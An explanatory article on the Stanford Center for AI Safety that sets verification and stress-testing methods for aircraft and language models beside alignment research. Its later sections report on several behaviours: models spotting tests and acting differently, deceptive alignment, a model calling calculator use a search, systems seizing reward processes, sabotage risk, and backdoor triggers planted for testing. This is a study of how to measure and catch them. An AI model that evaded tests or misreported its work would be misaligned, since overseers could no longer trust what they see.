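# The Stanford Center for AI Safety and its relation to AI alignment research

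## The Center and two meanings of AI safety

The Stanford Center for AI Safety (SAFE) is a research center in Stanford University's School of Engineering. Its members study how to show that systems with AI components, such as self-driving cars, aircraft software and language models, behave acceptably before people rely on them. Three professors direct it. Clark Barrett, a computer scientist, works on formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check hardware and software. Grace Gao works on navigation and Mykel Kochenderfer on decision-making under uncertainty, both in the Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The Center is separate from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that became active in 2022 and focuses on catastrophic risk.

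AI alignment is a neighboring field that starts from a different question: whether an AI system pursues the goals its designers or users intend. Many alignment researchers took up the subject because they fear a very capable system with the wrong goals could do irreversible damage. Researchers in both fields call their work AI safety. People disagree about what that phrase covers, and how much the two fields have in common depends partly on its definition.

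### History, structure and stated aims

The Center's founding date is uncertain. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* places the launch in 2018 because the oldest archived copy of the Center's website dates from October 25 of that year, and the timeline's editors found no launch announcement. The Center existed by March 2019, when Stanford opened its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Adams's *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* lists a "Center for AI Safety" among the new institute's partners, three years before CAIS began work.

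The Center runs as an industrial affiliates program, a Stanford arrangement in which companies pay an annual fee for access to a research group. University policy for these programs requires openness in research and leaves faculty free to choose their own topics and methods. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026), a brochure for prospective corporate partners, reports annual fees of $50,000 to $300,000 and more than 16 affiliated faculty in seven departments.

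The Stanford Center for AI Safety was smaller at first, and an early, undated membership document listed four professors: Barrett, Kochenderfer, David Dill (formal verification) and Dorsa Sadigh (robots that interact with people). The contact was Anthony Corso, executive director from 2021 to 2024, so this version dates from 2021 or later. It listed three topics. "Formal techniques" meant writing precise requirements for systems with AI components, proving that the systems meet them, and generating test cases. "Learning and control" meant getting systems to explore and plan safely. "Transparency" covered fairness, explanation, and the diagnosis and repair of faults. The document did not mention alignment or catastrophe, and gave the mission as building trustworthy systems and establishing confidence in their behavior, to help society adopt them.

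By 2024 the Stanford Center for AI Safety had broadened its membership. It listed fifteen professors, including a legal scholar and Steve Luby, an epidemiologist who also studies existential risks. Its three topics had not changed, and it broadened its agenda only later.

The new agenda appears in the overview of February 2026, which has five research areas:

- autonomous and safety-critical systems
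- verification, validation and assurance
- foundation model safety
- human-AI collaboration and oversight
- trustworthy AI, governance and policy

A foundation model is a large model, such as a language model, that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. Alignment is one topic under that heading, along with robustness against adversarial inputs and safe deployment. The Center's mission has also broadened to AI that is "safe, trustworthy, and beneficial for humanity," although Stanford University's *Center of AI Safety (SAFE)* events page still has the old wording.

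The paragraph titled "Philosophy" is identical in the early document, the 2024 version and the 2026 overview. According to this paragraph, AI is entering manufacturing, transportation, aerospace and healthcare, but humans find it very hard to reason about machine-learned systems. The paragraph describes this as unsatisfactory if such components are to be used in safety-critical systems, whose failure can injure or kill. The proposed remedies are verification, robustness, safe learning, explainability and fairness.

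The brochure is weak evidence that alignment has become part of the Center's program, since its purpose is to attract companies. The Center's 2026 home page lists a different set of five areas: the three original topics, plus governance and human-AI interaction. Alignment is not among them, though the vision statement above them includes "alignment with human values." The Center's *Our People* page is more informative. Of the 39 graduate students listed there, two give alignment as their topic and four work on positioning or navigation for the Moon.

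That count somewhat understates the overlap, because a few others study language models under labels such as runtime safeguards or failures in reasoning. Language models also took up much of the program for the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *SAFE Annual Meeting 2026* (2026), whose theme was "Trust, Verified." The speakers included the heads of safeguards at Anthropic and of safety at Cohere, both developers of language models, and one student talk was about stress tests for making such models less deceptive. Kochenderfer's keynote was titled "How do we know it is safe?", a question that also applied to aircraft decades ago.

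### Specification, verification, validation and alignment

Aircraft collision avoidance helps explain the basic terms, and part of the Center's outlook comes from it. Before Stanford, Kochenderfer worked at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory on research that led to ACAS X, an onboard system that detects nearby aircraft and recommends maneuvers to pilots (Stanford HAI, *The Evolution of Safety*, 2025).

A **specification** is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. A specification for a collision-avoidance system might require that two aircraft never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. Such a rule makes it clear whether a given flight broke it.

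**Verification** is checking that the system meets its specification. Testing is one way to do this, but it covers only the cases that someone tries. *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, a chapter of a software-engineering textbook by Pezzè and Young (2008), gives the example of a trivial program that adds two 32-bit whole numbers. It has 2^64 possible inputs, so a full check would take nearly 600 years at a billion tests a second. (The book's figure of 30,000 years is an arithmetic error.) Formal verification instead uses a mathematical proof that covers every case, within stated assumptions. For the aircraft system, those would include how fast each plane can climb and how soon the pilot reacts. The proof no longer applies if a real pilot reacts more slowly than assumed.

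**Validation**, in Pezzè and Young's classical sense, means checking whether a system serves its users' real needs. It is separate from verification because the people who write specifications can make mistakes. For example, a system that keeps every pair of aircraft apart but sounds so many alarms that pilots switch it off would pass verification but fail validation. Pezzè and Young call a system that matches its specification "dependable" and one that meets its actual goals "useful," and they accept that usefulness is a matter of human judgment on which people may disagree.

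**Alignment** is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Suppose the engineers have a computer search for the avoidance rules that earn the best numerical score, with a large penalty for a collision and a small one for each alert. This can go wrong in two ways. The score may not reflect what the engineers want. If the penalty for alerts is too large, the best-scoring rules will give no alert in encounters where any pilot would want one. Even with a good score, the system may learn behavior that works in the training encounters but fails in unfamiliar ones. A collision-avoidance system can only recommend a handful of maneuvers, which limits the damage in both cases. An AI agent that writes software and acts on the internet has far more ways to follow its instructions literally without doing what was intended.

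The first of those failures is a validation problem in the traditional software engineering sense. A textbook on ordinary software already described the risk that a system might do exactly what its makers specified and still not do what anyone needed. In that respect, alignment is closer to engineering than its separate literature suggests.

At the Center, however, "validation" usually has a narrower meaning. Kochenderfer describes it as running very large numbers of simulations, collecting enough failures to sort them into types, and estimating a **failure probability**, the chance that the system violates its specification under a stated model of its operating conditions. In Pezzè and Young's vocabulary, this is a measure of reliability, which belongs with verification. Someone must decide what counts as a failure before this work can start.

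In aviation, failure is easy to define. Safety there means avoiding "metal hitting metal," in Kochenderfer's words. Kochenderfer acknowledges that other applications need other definitions, and gives the example of a chat agent that should explain why striking flint with a knife makes a spark but should not give detailed instructions for a bomb. Reasonable people would disagree about many of the requests that fall between those two. Kochenderfer also calls the validation of language models a major focus of current research. Before anyone can count a language model's failures, somebody has to work out what users and society want from it, and that is a good part of the alignment question.

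### What the field covers

The two groups also focus on different harms. Pezzè and Young define safety as avoiding particular hazardous behaviors, which suits the Center's traditional subjects of collisions, surgical robots' mistakes, and power failures. Kochenderfer's longer list includes lost jobs and false or racist output from language models. The main worry in the HAI interview is that society will come to depend on AI systems before anyone properly understands them.

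Alignment researchers more often think of a system that escapes human control. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) summarize the usual argument in *What Is AI Safety?* As AI systems grow more capable, they will take longer sequences of actions toward distant goals without supervision. More resources make many goals easier to reach, so such systems may tend to accumulate resources at the expense of human interests. Catastrophic risk covers more than misaligned goals. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) at CAIS, also includes deliberate misuse by people.

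The groups' concerns overlap. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the profile *Clark Barrett*. In it, Barrett describes existential risk as one of the aspects of AI safety the Center cares about, and expects techniques for explaining complex AI systems to be crucial in reducing it.

Concerns this varied make the word "safe" hard to define. CASMI's *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence* describes a January 2023 meeting where safety engineers, AI researchers and lawyers tried to work out why the community could not define it. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose a simple definition of the field as a whole, the Safety Conception, under which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce any harm from AI systems, by any method. Many researchers would agree with this definition if asked,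 but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that in practice the field often uses one of two narrower ones.

The Catastrophic Conception restricts AI safety to large-scale disasters from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and that the techniques largely apply regardless of the size of the harm. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training text. The narrow definition also works as a form of gatekeeping, because it requires researchers to argue that their findings will carry over to future systems, and those who bother to do so are mostly people who already accept the definition.

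The Engineering Conception makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards, estimates how likely they are and reduces the risk. Much of the field fits this definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves cite work led by Corso, the Center's former executive director, on the reliability of machine-learning systems. But the definition leaves out philosophical work on what alignment means, theoretical work on whether intelligent agents would seek power, and proposals to license large models. It also describes the Center poorly. The Center practices safety engineering but does not claim that AI safety is limited to it, and its affiliates include a psychiatrist and its research areas include governance.

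Harding and Kirk-Giannini then compare three imaginary research communities, one for each definition, and conclude that the broad one would prevent the most harm. This proves less than it seems to, because they stipulate that the broad community ranks projects only by expected harm reduction, which ensures that it comes out ahead. In a real field with a broad label, money and attention would also go to projects that show results quickly, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess.

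The best reason for the catastrophic definition is that nobody gets a second attempt after an unrecoverable disaster, so the research has to come before the evidence. Such research will tend to lose out to projects with measurable results unless some group reserves a place for it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that catastrophic risks would still get priority wherever the merits justified it, though they suspect the merits often would not. A reader who thinks disaster is more likely than they do has grounds to prefer the narrower field.

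The main argument for the engineering definition is that it requires evidence. Good intentions are enough to qualify a project under the Safety Conception, whereas an engineer has to produce a hazard analysis or a failure rate that an outsider can check. Aviation is a clear success for the engineering approach. Kochenderfer notes that a few decades separate the Wright brothers' biplane from early commercial airliners, and that a cruising jet is now one of the safest places to be. Engineers made this progress in small steps, learning from trials. The method works only if early failures are small enough to survive and study, and people who define AI safety by catastrophe doubt that this will be true of advanced AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that harms from autonomous AI agents have no analogue in traditional safety engineering.

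## The engineering position: show that a system meets its requirements

Researchers in the Center's tradition hold that nobody should rely on a system until its makers have shown, with evidence an outsider can check, that it meets its requirements. They argue mainly from aviation's safety record, which Kochenderfer also takes as a lesson in proceeding gradually. In the 2025 interview with Stanford HAI, he says that nobody would want the first bridge they ever built to be the Golden Gate. Engineers start with something basic and move on to harder projects. For driverless cars, that means starting with realistic simulation, then running a limited service in a few places and expanding it gradually, while feeding experience from the road back into the simulator. Kochenderfer gives Waymo's robotaxis as the example.

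Aircraft collision avoidance systems entered use the same way. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes two kinds of flight test that supplement simulation. In the first, crews fly scripted encounters in controlled airspace, partly to check the simulators' accuracy. In the second, airline pilots use the system in real operations. ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for large passenger aircraft, went through two major tests with scripted encounters and then nine months of evaluation flights across the United States.

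Kochenderfer sees much less of this discipline in AI, where most of the effort goes into building systems and little into evaluating them rigorously before release. The worry that society will depend on AI too soon inspired the textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (2026). According to the Penguin Random House catalog, the book covers sampling-based searches for failures, formal methods, and ways to monitor a system while it runs. Kochenderfer wants companies to use such tools to make their systems safe, not just to pass certification, and points out that a single major accident can be catastrophic for the company too.

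The approach does not require a theory of an AI system's goals. A collision counts as a failure whether a bad sensor, a programming error or a badly trained network caused it, and the engineer's job is to find out how often collisions happen and make them less frequent. Kochenderfer acknowledges that simulation can only help build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. He says there is "no hard guarantee" that the simulator caught everything, and an unrealistic simulator can make a system look far safer or far more dangerous than it is.

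### Proof and its limits

Mathematical proof offers a stronger guarantee on a narrower question. The Center's best-known example comes from ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones. It looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks totaling less than three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the two speeds. It then scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system gives the one with the lowest score.

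Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the inputs vary continuously, so a dangerous answer could lie between any two tested points. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to rule out such answers by proof. Barrett, Dill and Kochenderfer, three of the four professors on the Center's early membership list, worked on the paper.

One property they checked requires that the network never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and closing. It covers cases where that aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead and flying almost directly toward the drone, and both are moving at 960 feet a second or more.

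The solver searches for a counterexample, an input in that region for which the network gives the forbidden answer. Networks of this kind compute weighted sums and pass the results through units called ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Weighted sums are easy to handle because a standard algorithm called the simplex method can determine whether a set of linear equations and inequalities has a solution. ReLUs are harder because they follow one rule for positive inputs and another for negative ones, but each rule is linear on its own. The solver can therefore split the problem into two cases, one where a given unit's input is positive and one where it is negative, and search each. If neither case contains a counterexample, the network never gives the forbidden answer in that region.

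Suppose a toy network takes an input x between −1 and 1. One unit computes max(0, x), another computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. We can prove that the output never exceeds 1 for any of the infinitely many possible inputs by checking two cases. If x is positive or zero, the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the output is −x, which is also at most 1.

With 300 ReLUs, each ACAS Xu network has up to 2^300 cases (more than 10^90). Reluplex reduces the number it has to check by delaying splits. It allows temporary violations of the ReLU rule while it searches for a solution, repairs them one at a time, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Each split also narrows the range of values the other units can take. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units determined all the rest. They checked the head-on property on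 42 of the 45 networks and found that it held on all 42, which took 52,080 splits and just under eight hours of computing.

Some of the other checks ran out of time. One found an input on which a network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy, and the engineers planned to retrain the network. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never receive the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, which the engineers decided was acceptable, so the fault lay in the specification. A solver can show that a system and its specification disagree, but people have to decide which is wrong.

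Even the successful proofs have two limitations. Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so Katz and colleagues did not claim that its answers were strictly guaranteed. The proofs also cover only the networks' advice. The researchers left for later work the question of whether aircraft that follow it avoid each other.

Katz and colleagues also proved that checking such properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Each added unit can double the number of cases. But solvers have improved greatly since 2017, as an annual competition shows. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks within a limit of 116 seconds each. The same checks took anywhere from seconds to days when researchers first ran them, and some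 never finished. Two researchers had the AI coding agent Claude Code write Vibecheck, the runner-up among 13 tools, over two months.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had these results on five of the competition's problem sets. A check counts as settled if the tool proved the property or found a counterexample.

| Network | Parameters | Checks | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
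| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| Mid-sized image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

VGG16 was the largest network in the competition, and the results show that size is not the only obstacle. The VGG16 properties say that the network's answer for a particular image will not change if someone alters its pixels slightly. That is a small region of possible inputs, and in a small region most units stay on one side of zero and need no split. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, contain operations that are harder to analyze than ReLUs, and the competition used versions with only two or three layers. (One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer checks. It also gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other problems,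 and the transformer set contains few cases that would expose a false proof.)

Proofs about language models are at an early stage. The sentence classifiers in the table are filters that recognize, for example, when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the proof covers only the small filter that processes them. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further, with a method for certifying that GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, will not change its next word when the numbers representing one particular input shift very slightly. This is weaker than a proof, because the method uses a safety margin that the researchers widened until random sampling found no false certificates. It is also far from showing that a much larger model will never give dangerous advice, which nobody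 has yet defined mathematically.

### Searching for failures

When Center researchers cannot prove that a system meets its requirements, they "trade formal guarantees for scalability," as a Stanford AI Lab introduction to the subject puts it. They treat the system as a black box, run it in a simulator, and try to make it fail. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss et al., 2020) describes the general setup. A test program, the adversary, controls disturbances such as sensor noise, weather or the behavior of other drivers, and a specification defines what counts as failure. Researchers also build a disturbance model, p(x), from recorded data or expert judgment. It gives the probability of each sequence of disturbances x in real operation.

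The adversary can have three goals:

- **Falsification:** find any x that makes the system fail.
- **Most-likely failure analysis:** among all the x that make the system fail, find the one with the highest p(x).
- **Failure probability estimation:** work out how often the system will fail if disturbances occur as p(x) predicts.

The right goal depends on the system. Corso, then the Center's executive director, explains in Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022) that aviation is cautious enough to care about any failure. For a car in a city, a tester can always invent some freak situation that ends in a crash, so it is more useful to find the most likely crashes. Designers then know what to fix first.

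Random search is a poor way to find failures in a mature system, because nearly every run ends safely. Adaptive stress testing, which Center researchers and their NASA colleagues developed, uses the results of each run to choose where to search next. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied it to prototypes of the ACAS X collision avoidance system while the Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. The simulator modeled the aircraft, their sensors and their pilots, and used random number generators for all chance events. The test program controlled only the seeds, the starting numbers that determine the generators' output, so it could steer an encounter without access to the system's inner workings. The method therefore also suits companies that want to keep their designs private.

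At each step of a simulated encounter, the program picks a seed and receives the probability of the resulting events. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) gives the scoring rule for this case. Failure is a near mid-air collision, defined as a breach of the 500-foot and 100-foot separation limits. Runs that end in failure rank above all others, and their score is the sum of the logarithms of each step's probability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable path to a near collision scores highest. The program builds a tree of choices and runs more simulations on the branches that have scored well.

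The researchers tested encounters between two and three aircraft. They also compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was to replace, because a new system can be safer overall and still fail in some encounters that the old one handled. They gave their findings to the developers, who could still change the design.

A search that finds no failure is harder to interpret. Corso says confidence grows the longer the algorithms run without finding one, but how much it should grow is an open question, according to the Stanford AI Lab's introduction. With plain random simulation, after n runs without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about 3/n, so 1.5 million such runs would put the limit at two in a million. This formula does not apply to a guided search, because its runs are not a random sample of normal operation. Corso said in 2022 that methods of this kind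 were not yet enough for formal approval. Of the nine available tools in the survey, only two did anything beyond falsification.

### Estimating how often a system fails

Regulators usually want a numerical estimate of how likely a system is to fail. Suppose a sensor's error follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails whenever the error exceeds 4.75. The failure probability is then about one in a million. A statistical table gives the answer for a case this simple, but for a real system researchers have to estimate it by running a simulator.

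Plain simulation draws errors from the bell curve and counts the share that cause a failure. If P is the failure probability and n is the number of runs, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of P, is about 1/√(nP). Reducing it to 10% requires about 100 failures, and therefore about 98 million runs, which would take about three years at one second each. In *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, a talk from NASA's Ames Research Center, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) call this method inefficient and inaccurate for rare failures.

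Importance sampling draws the errors from a different distribution, q, under which failures are common, and then corrects for having done so. Here q can be a bell curve of the same width centered on 4.75, so that half of all runs fail. Each failure then counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure, where p is the true distribution of errors. This ratio is small when q produces an error much more often than real life would. The estimate is the average over all n runs:

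P ≈ (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x) if x > 4.75, and w(x) = 0 otherwise

For these two curves, p(x)/q(x) equals exp(11.28 − 4.75x). An error of just over 4.75 counts as about 13 millionths of a failure, and an error of 5.5 as about a third of a millionth. The average of these weights over all runs, with zero for each run that did not fail, is about one millionth, which is the right answer. This method reaches the same 10% precision with about 540 runs.

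However precise the estimate is, it depends on the assumed p(x) and on what counts as a failure. If the sensor's real errors have a standard deviation of 1.1, the true failure probability is nearly eight in a million, and no number of further runs with the wrong p(x) would reveal this. If engineers instead count any error above 4.5 as a failure, the probability more than triples.

A bad choice of q can make the estimate miss failures. Suppose the system also fails when the error is below −4.75. The real failure probability is then twice as high, but samples centered on +4.75 will almost never fall below −4.75. The estimate would still be one in a million, with the same apparent precision.

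In this example, it was obvious where to center q. Real systems have many uncertain inputs, and nobody knows in advance which combinations are dangerous. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues fit a fast-running statistical model that predicts which inputs will cause failures. They use its predictions to choose the next simulations and update it with the results. The procedure serves all three goals: finding failures, identifying the most likely one and estimating the failure probability. Two of the four researchers worked at Xwing, an aviation company, and the work is aimed at certification.

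### Extending the method to language models

Kochenderfer hopes to use language models in home robots and in assistants for pilots because the models hold so much common-sense knowledge. Before that, someone has to make sure the models do not invent facts or give harmful information. Schmidt Sciences' page on Kochenderfer describes a project in its Science of Trustworthy AI program to build an automated framework for evaluating language models using adaptive stress testing.

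The method carries over fairly naturally to language models because it doesn't require looking inside the system. The language model takes the place of the collision-avoidance software, and the test program varies what users might ask. Emphasizing likely failures would be useful because a bad answer that comes up once in a thousand ordinary conversations affects far more people than one that requires a bizarre request. Developers could also use a measured failure rate to check whether a new version is better than the last. The rate would have to be very low for a large service, though. With a billion conversations a day, a failure probability of one in a million would still produce a thousand failures daily.

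The two things that mattered most in the sensor example, a way to identify failures and a disturbance model, are also much harder to supply for a language model. People often disagree about whether an answer is harmful, and an automated test needs an automated judge, which can be wrong. The disturbance model is a bigger problem. Engineers can record and model air traffic patterns, but for a language model, p(x) would have to describe what millions of people will type, and those people change their behavior in response to the system. Someone who discovers a request that produces a forbidden answer can repeat and share it, so a failure that was rare in testing may soon be common. Alignment researchers also worry that a capable model might recognize the test and behave differently outside it.

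## The alignment position and the points of disagreement

Alignment researchers also want evidence, but many doubt that a written requirement and a measured failure rate are enough for a system that pursues goals. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) summarizes their case. Its 17 co-authors include the Center's Clark Barrett, as well as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers who warn of catastrophe.

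The alignment position starts with the gap between what designers specify and what they intend, as in the collision-avoidance system whose penalty for alerts was too large. This gap matters most in unfamiliar situations, some of which powerful AI will itself create.

Even a correct specification may not be enough, because the system may not adopt the goal its designers specified. For example, a system rewarded for results people approve of can earn the reward by doing what they want or by taking control of the process that assigns it. A system inclined to take control may look just like a well-behaved one until it gets the chance.

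Either mistake becomes more harmful as AI systems become more capable. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the more intelligent side in a conflict to have the kind of advantage a chess grandmaster has over a novice. If AI systems become much more intelligent than people and have different interests, human interests will lose out.

Researchers have seen faulty specifications and misdirected goals in existing systems. The argument about highly intelligent systems is an extrapolation, since nobody has yet faced one as an opponent. An engineer could accept the entire alignment position and still hope that gradual deployment will expose mistakes while they are small.

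### Who supplies the requirement

"Keep aircraft apart" is easy to write as a specification, but Dalrymple and colleagues explain why "never give harmful advice" is not. Whether advice harms someone depends on that person and their circumstances, so applying the rule would require a detailed model of the world. Designers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

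A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, avoids these difficulties, but it may track harm well only until a system starts working to reduce it. The system could reduce complaints by flattering users or hiding its mistakes. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Seshia, Sadigh (an early member of the Center) and Sastry give an engineering answer in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They concede that a formal specification may be impossible for some learned components. For example, nobody has a mathematical definition of what a pedestrian looks like. They propose specifying the behavior of the whole vehicle instead, such as keeping a minimum distance from any object. A car that fails to see a pedestrian will break this rule, even though the rule does not specify how the network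 should recognize one.

This works well for cars because much of the harm they cause involves getting too close to something. A chatbot causes harm mainly through what people do with its answers, and no sensor on the system can measure that.

Another option is to learn the requirement from human choices. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most kinds of data fit several different sets of preferences, however much data there is. A commuter who always takes the train may dislike driving or want to save money. The two explanations predict the same choices until the fare doubles. A learned requirement is also hard to inspect, and it gives engineers one more learned component to check.

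*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) tracked 20 types of misbehavior in ChatGPT conversations across four model releases and also searched for types not on its list. It found one, "calculator hacking," in which GPT-5.1 used a web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. So in ordinary chat, a list of prohibitions covered nearly everything the audits could detect. This is better than the alignment argument might suggest, but the audits relied on AI graders and could have missed subtler problems.

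Agents that act for days with little supervision would be a harder test. Developers could finalize their list of forbidden behaviors before releasing such an agent, then measure how much of the serious harm it caused came from behaviors not on the list.

### Whether tests can rule out deliberate failure

A failure probability measured in testing is only useful if the system behaves the same way in use. Aircraft sensors do, because their errors do not depend on whether the sensors are being tested. Alignment researchers worry about **deceptive alignment**, in which a system behaves well during a test because it detects the test, and behaves differently in use. If a system detected that every run was a test, even millions of runs without a failure would put no upper bound on its failure rate in use.

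*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes the stronger claim that passing a test may itself be evidence of deception. This is true only if a deceptive system is more likely to pass than an honest one, perhaps because the honest one makes careless mistakes. If both are equally likely to pass, passing is not evidence of either deception or honesty.

Current models are good at recognizing tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified traditional evaluations as tests almost 100% of the time, compared with 5.4% for real conversations. Models also sometimes reason in writing about what an evaluator might like or, when misbehaving, whether they will be caught. None of this proves deception, because a model can recognize a test and behave no differently. But Williams and colleagues say models sometimes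 do behave differently when they infer they are being evaluated.

One reply is to make tests look like real use. Williams and colleagues take recent conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, have the new model write the next response, and measure how often it misbehaves. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real conversations. Replaying real conversations also partly supplies the disturbance model that language models otherwise lack, because it shows what people actually type.

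OpenAI reports that the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5. When the frequency of a type of misbehavior changed by at least that factor after release, Williams and colleagues predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a standard set of difficult prompts. Their worst error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, where they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later measured 35.2. This error arose mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the model's tools accurately. Overall, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model.

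Deliberate failure could also be too rare for this method to find. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A model that waited for an unusual opportunity to do serious damage could behave perfectly in every replayed conversation.

### Estimating rare behavior

Alignment researchers have therefore turned to the statistics of rare events, including the importance sampling that Center researchers use. An early example is *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, by Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center. They gave random text to three small language models and estimated how often each would produce a particular next token (a word or part of one). The true probabilities, which they knew from about four billion runs, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each estimation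 method only about 65,000 runs, too few for plain sampling to be useful.

Importance sampling gave the best estimates, but it has to find inputs that trigger the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find one that produces a chosen output. The probability of that output is still easy to estimate by treating the function's outputs as random. They therefore also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activity, which does not require finding a trigger. This method beat plain sampling but not importance sampling.

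They suggest using such methods to detect deceptive alignment. Testers would define a range of inputs broad enough that anything the model might meet in use had some probability, however small, of appearing. They would then estimate the chance of a catastrophic action anywhere in that range. The model could still recognize an ordinary test, but the range would also include the situations in which it would misbehave. Testers would need a definition of catastrophe strict enough that the model could not meet it by accident, so they would face the specification problem again.

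They would also need to find the dangerous inputs or use a method that doesn't require them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs and so estimates their probability as zero, which is the worst kind of error for a safety test.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, instead measure how likely each test query is to produce a bad answer, even if it has not yet produced one. They use these probabilities to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of queries. If that highest probability is 10^−k, they assume that k shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

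Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a bad answer (k = 4), and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 1,000 chance (k = 3). Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then reduces k by a quarter. For the worst of 100,000 queries, k would be 3 × 0.75², or about 1.7. That is a chance of roughly one in 50.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. They also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, though a model's answers may not match what it would do. All their forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. They did not study what happens when the two differ, so the method addresses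 the scale of deployment but not deception.

A model can also answer the same request differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when asked each 10,000 times. The team estimated such probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition by using importance sampling, altering the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common. But harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one phrasing is a poor guide to another.

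In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) extend rare-event estimation to commercial models that outsiders cannot inspect, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They generate prompts from an artificial distribution and estimate how often a model's answer runs on far too long. Using the same distribution for every model allows fair comparisons, but they warn that the results do not estimate how often this happens in real use.

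Developers still rely on judgment to assess the risk of deliberate sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk from two of its models was "very low but not negligible." Anthropic based this conclusion on many kinds of evidence rather than on a measured failure rate.

Researchers could test the statistical methods by training a model to misbehave on a secret signal and asking an outside team to estimate how often it would do so. If the team estimated zero, the methods would be inadequate. Success would be encouraging, but a capable model might hide its intentions better than the researchers hid the signal.

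### Whether proof can reach advanced AI

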